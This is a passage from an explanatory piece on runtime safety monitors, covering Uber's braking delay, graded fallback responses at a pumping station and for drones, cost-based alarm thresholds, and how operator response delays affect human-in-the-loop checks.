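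The car was travelling at about 43 miles per hour and was about 23 metres from the pedestrian when the delay began. If it had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 15 miles per hour instead of 39.

Uber's one-second delay resembles a persistence rule, and it was dangerous because the car did nothing in the meantime. Braking gently during that second would have been a graded response. Uber later removed the delay. At the pumping station, waiting a minute before stopping the pumps usually does little harm because the sump takes much longer to fill. Engineers therefore need to compare any delay with how quickly a hazard can become irreversible.

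Some systems also have no safe intermediate state. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, note that a fallback can create new hazards, such as when a drone that has lost its vision lands in trees or on a road. They restrict normal flight so that the drone can always reach a place where it will be safe without its cameras, such as an open field. This makes the fallback safer but may force the drone to take longer routes even when nothing is wrong.

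Whether a response is mild can also depend on the operating regime. During a storm, slowing the pumps might flood the station. If a needless slowdown then does 100 units of harm instead of 5, and a needless shutdown does 500 instead of 50, the monitor should slow the pumps only when the probability of a hazard is above 11%, and stop them only when it is above 69%. If slowing the pumps does as much harm as stopping them, there is no reason to include it as a separate response.

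### When people cannot keep up

Asking a person to check each alarm can cause long delays when there are many alarms. Suppose a check takes an operator five minutes on average, and alarms arrive at random. With six alarms an hour, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of five minutes before a check begins. With ten an hour, the wait is 25 minutes, and with twelve or more, it grows without limit. The system stays in its holding state until the check is done, so a hold meant to last a few minutes may last for hours.

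Alarm fatigue and supervising several systems at once both make this worse. Christensen and colleagues cite an experiment in which operators performed worse when supervising three vessels instead of one. Another study they cite found that operators can need more than 20 seconds to take control of a highly automated inland vessel, even in simple situations. On conventional merchant ships, surveys suggest that a person can need minutes to reach the controls and understand the situation.

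Engineers therefore need to decide what the monitor should do if nobody replies in time. Stopping the system means that false positives cause shutdowns whenever the operators are busy, while letting it continue may leave a real hazard unchecked at those times. The expected-cost calculation can guide this choice too, but it has to use the time operators actually take to reply on a busy day.
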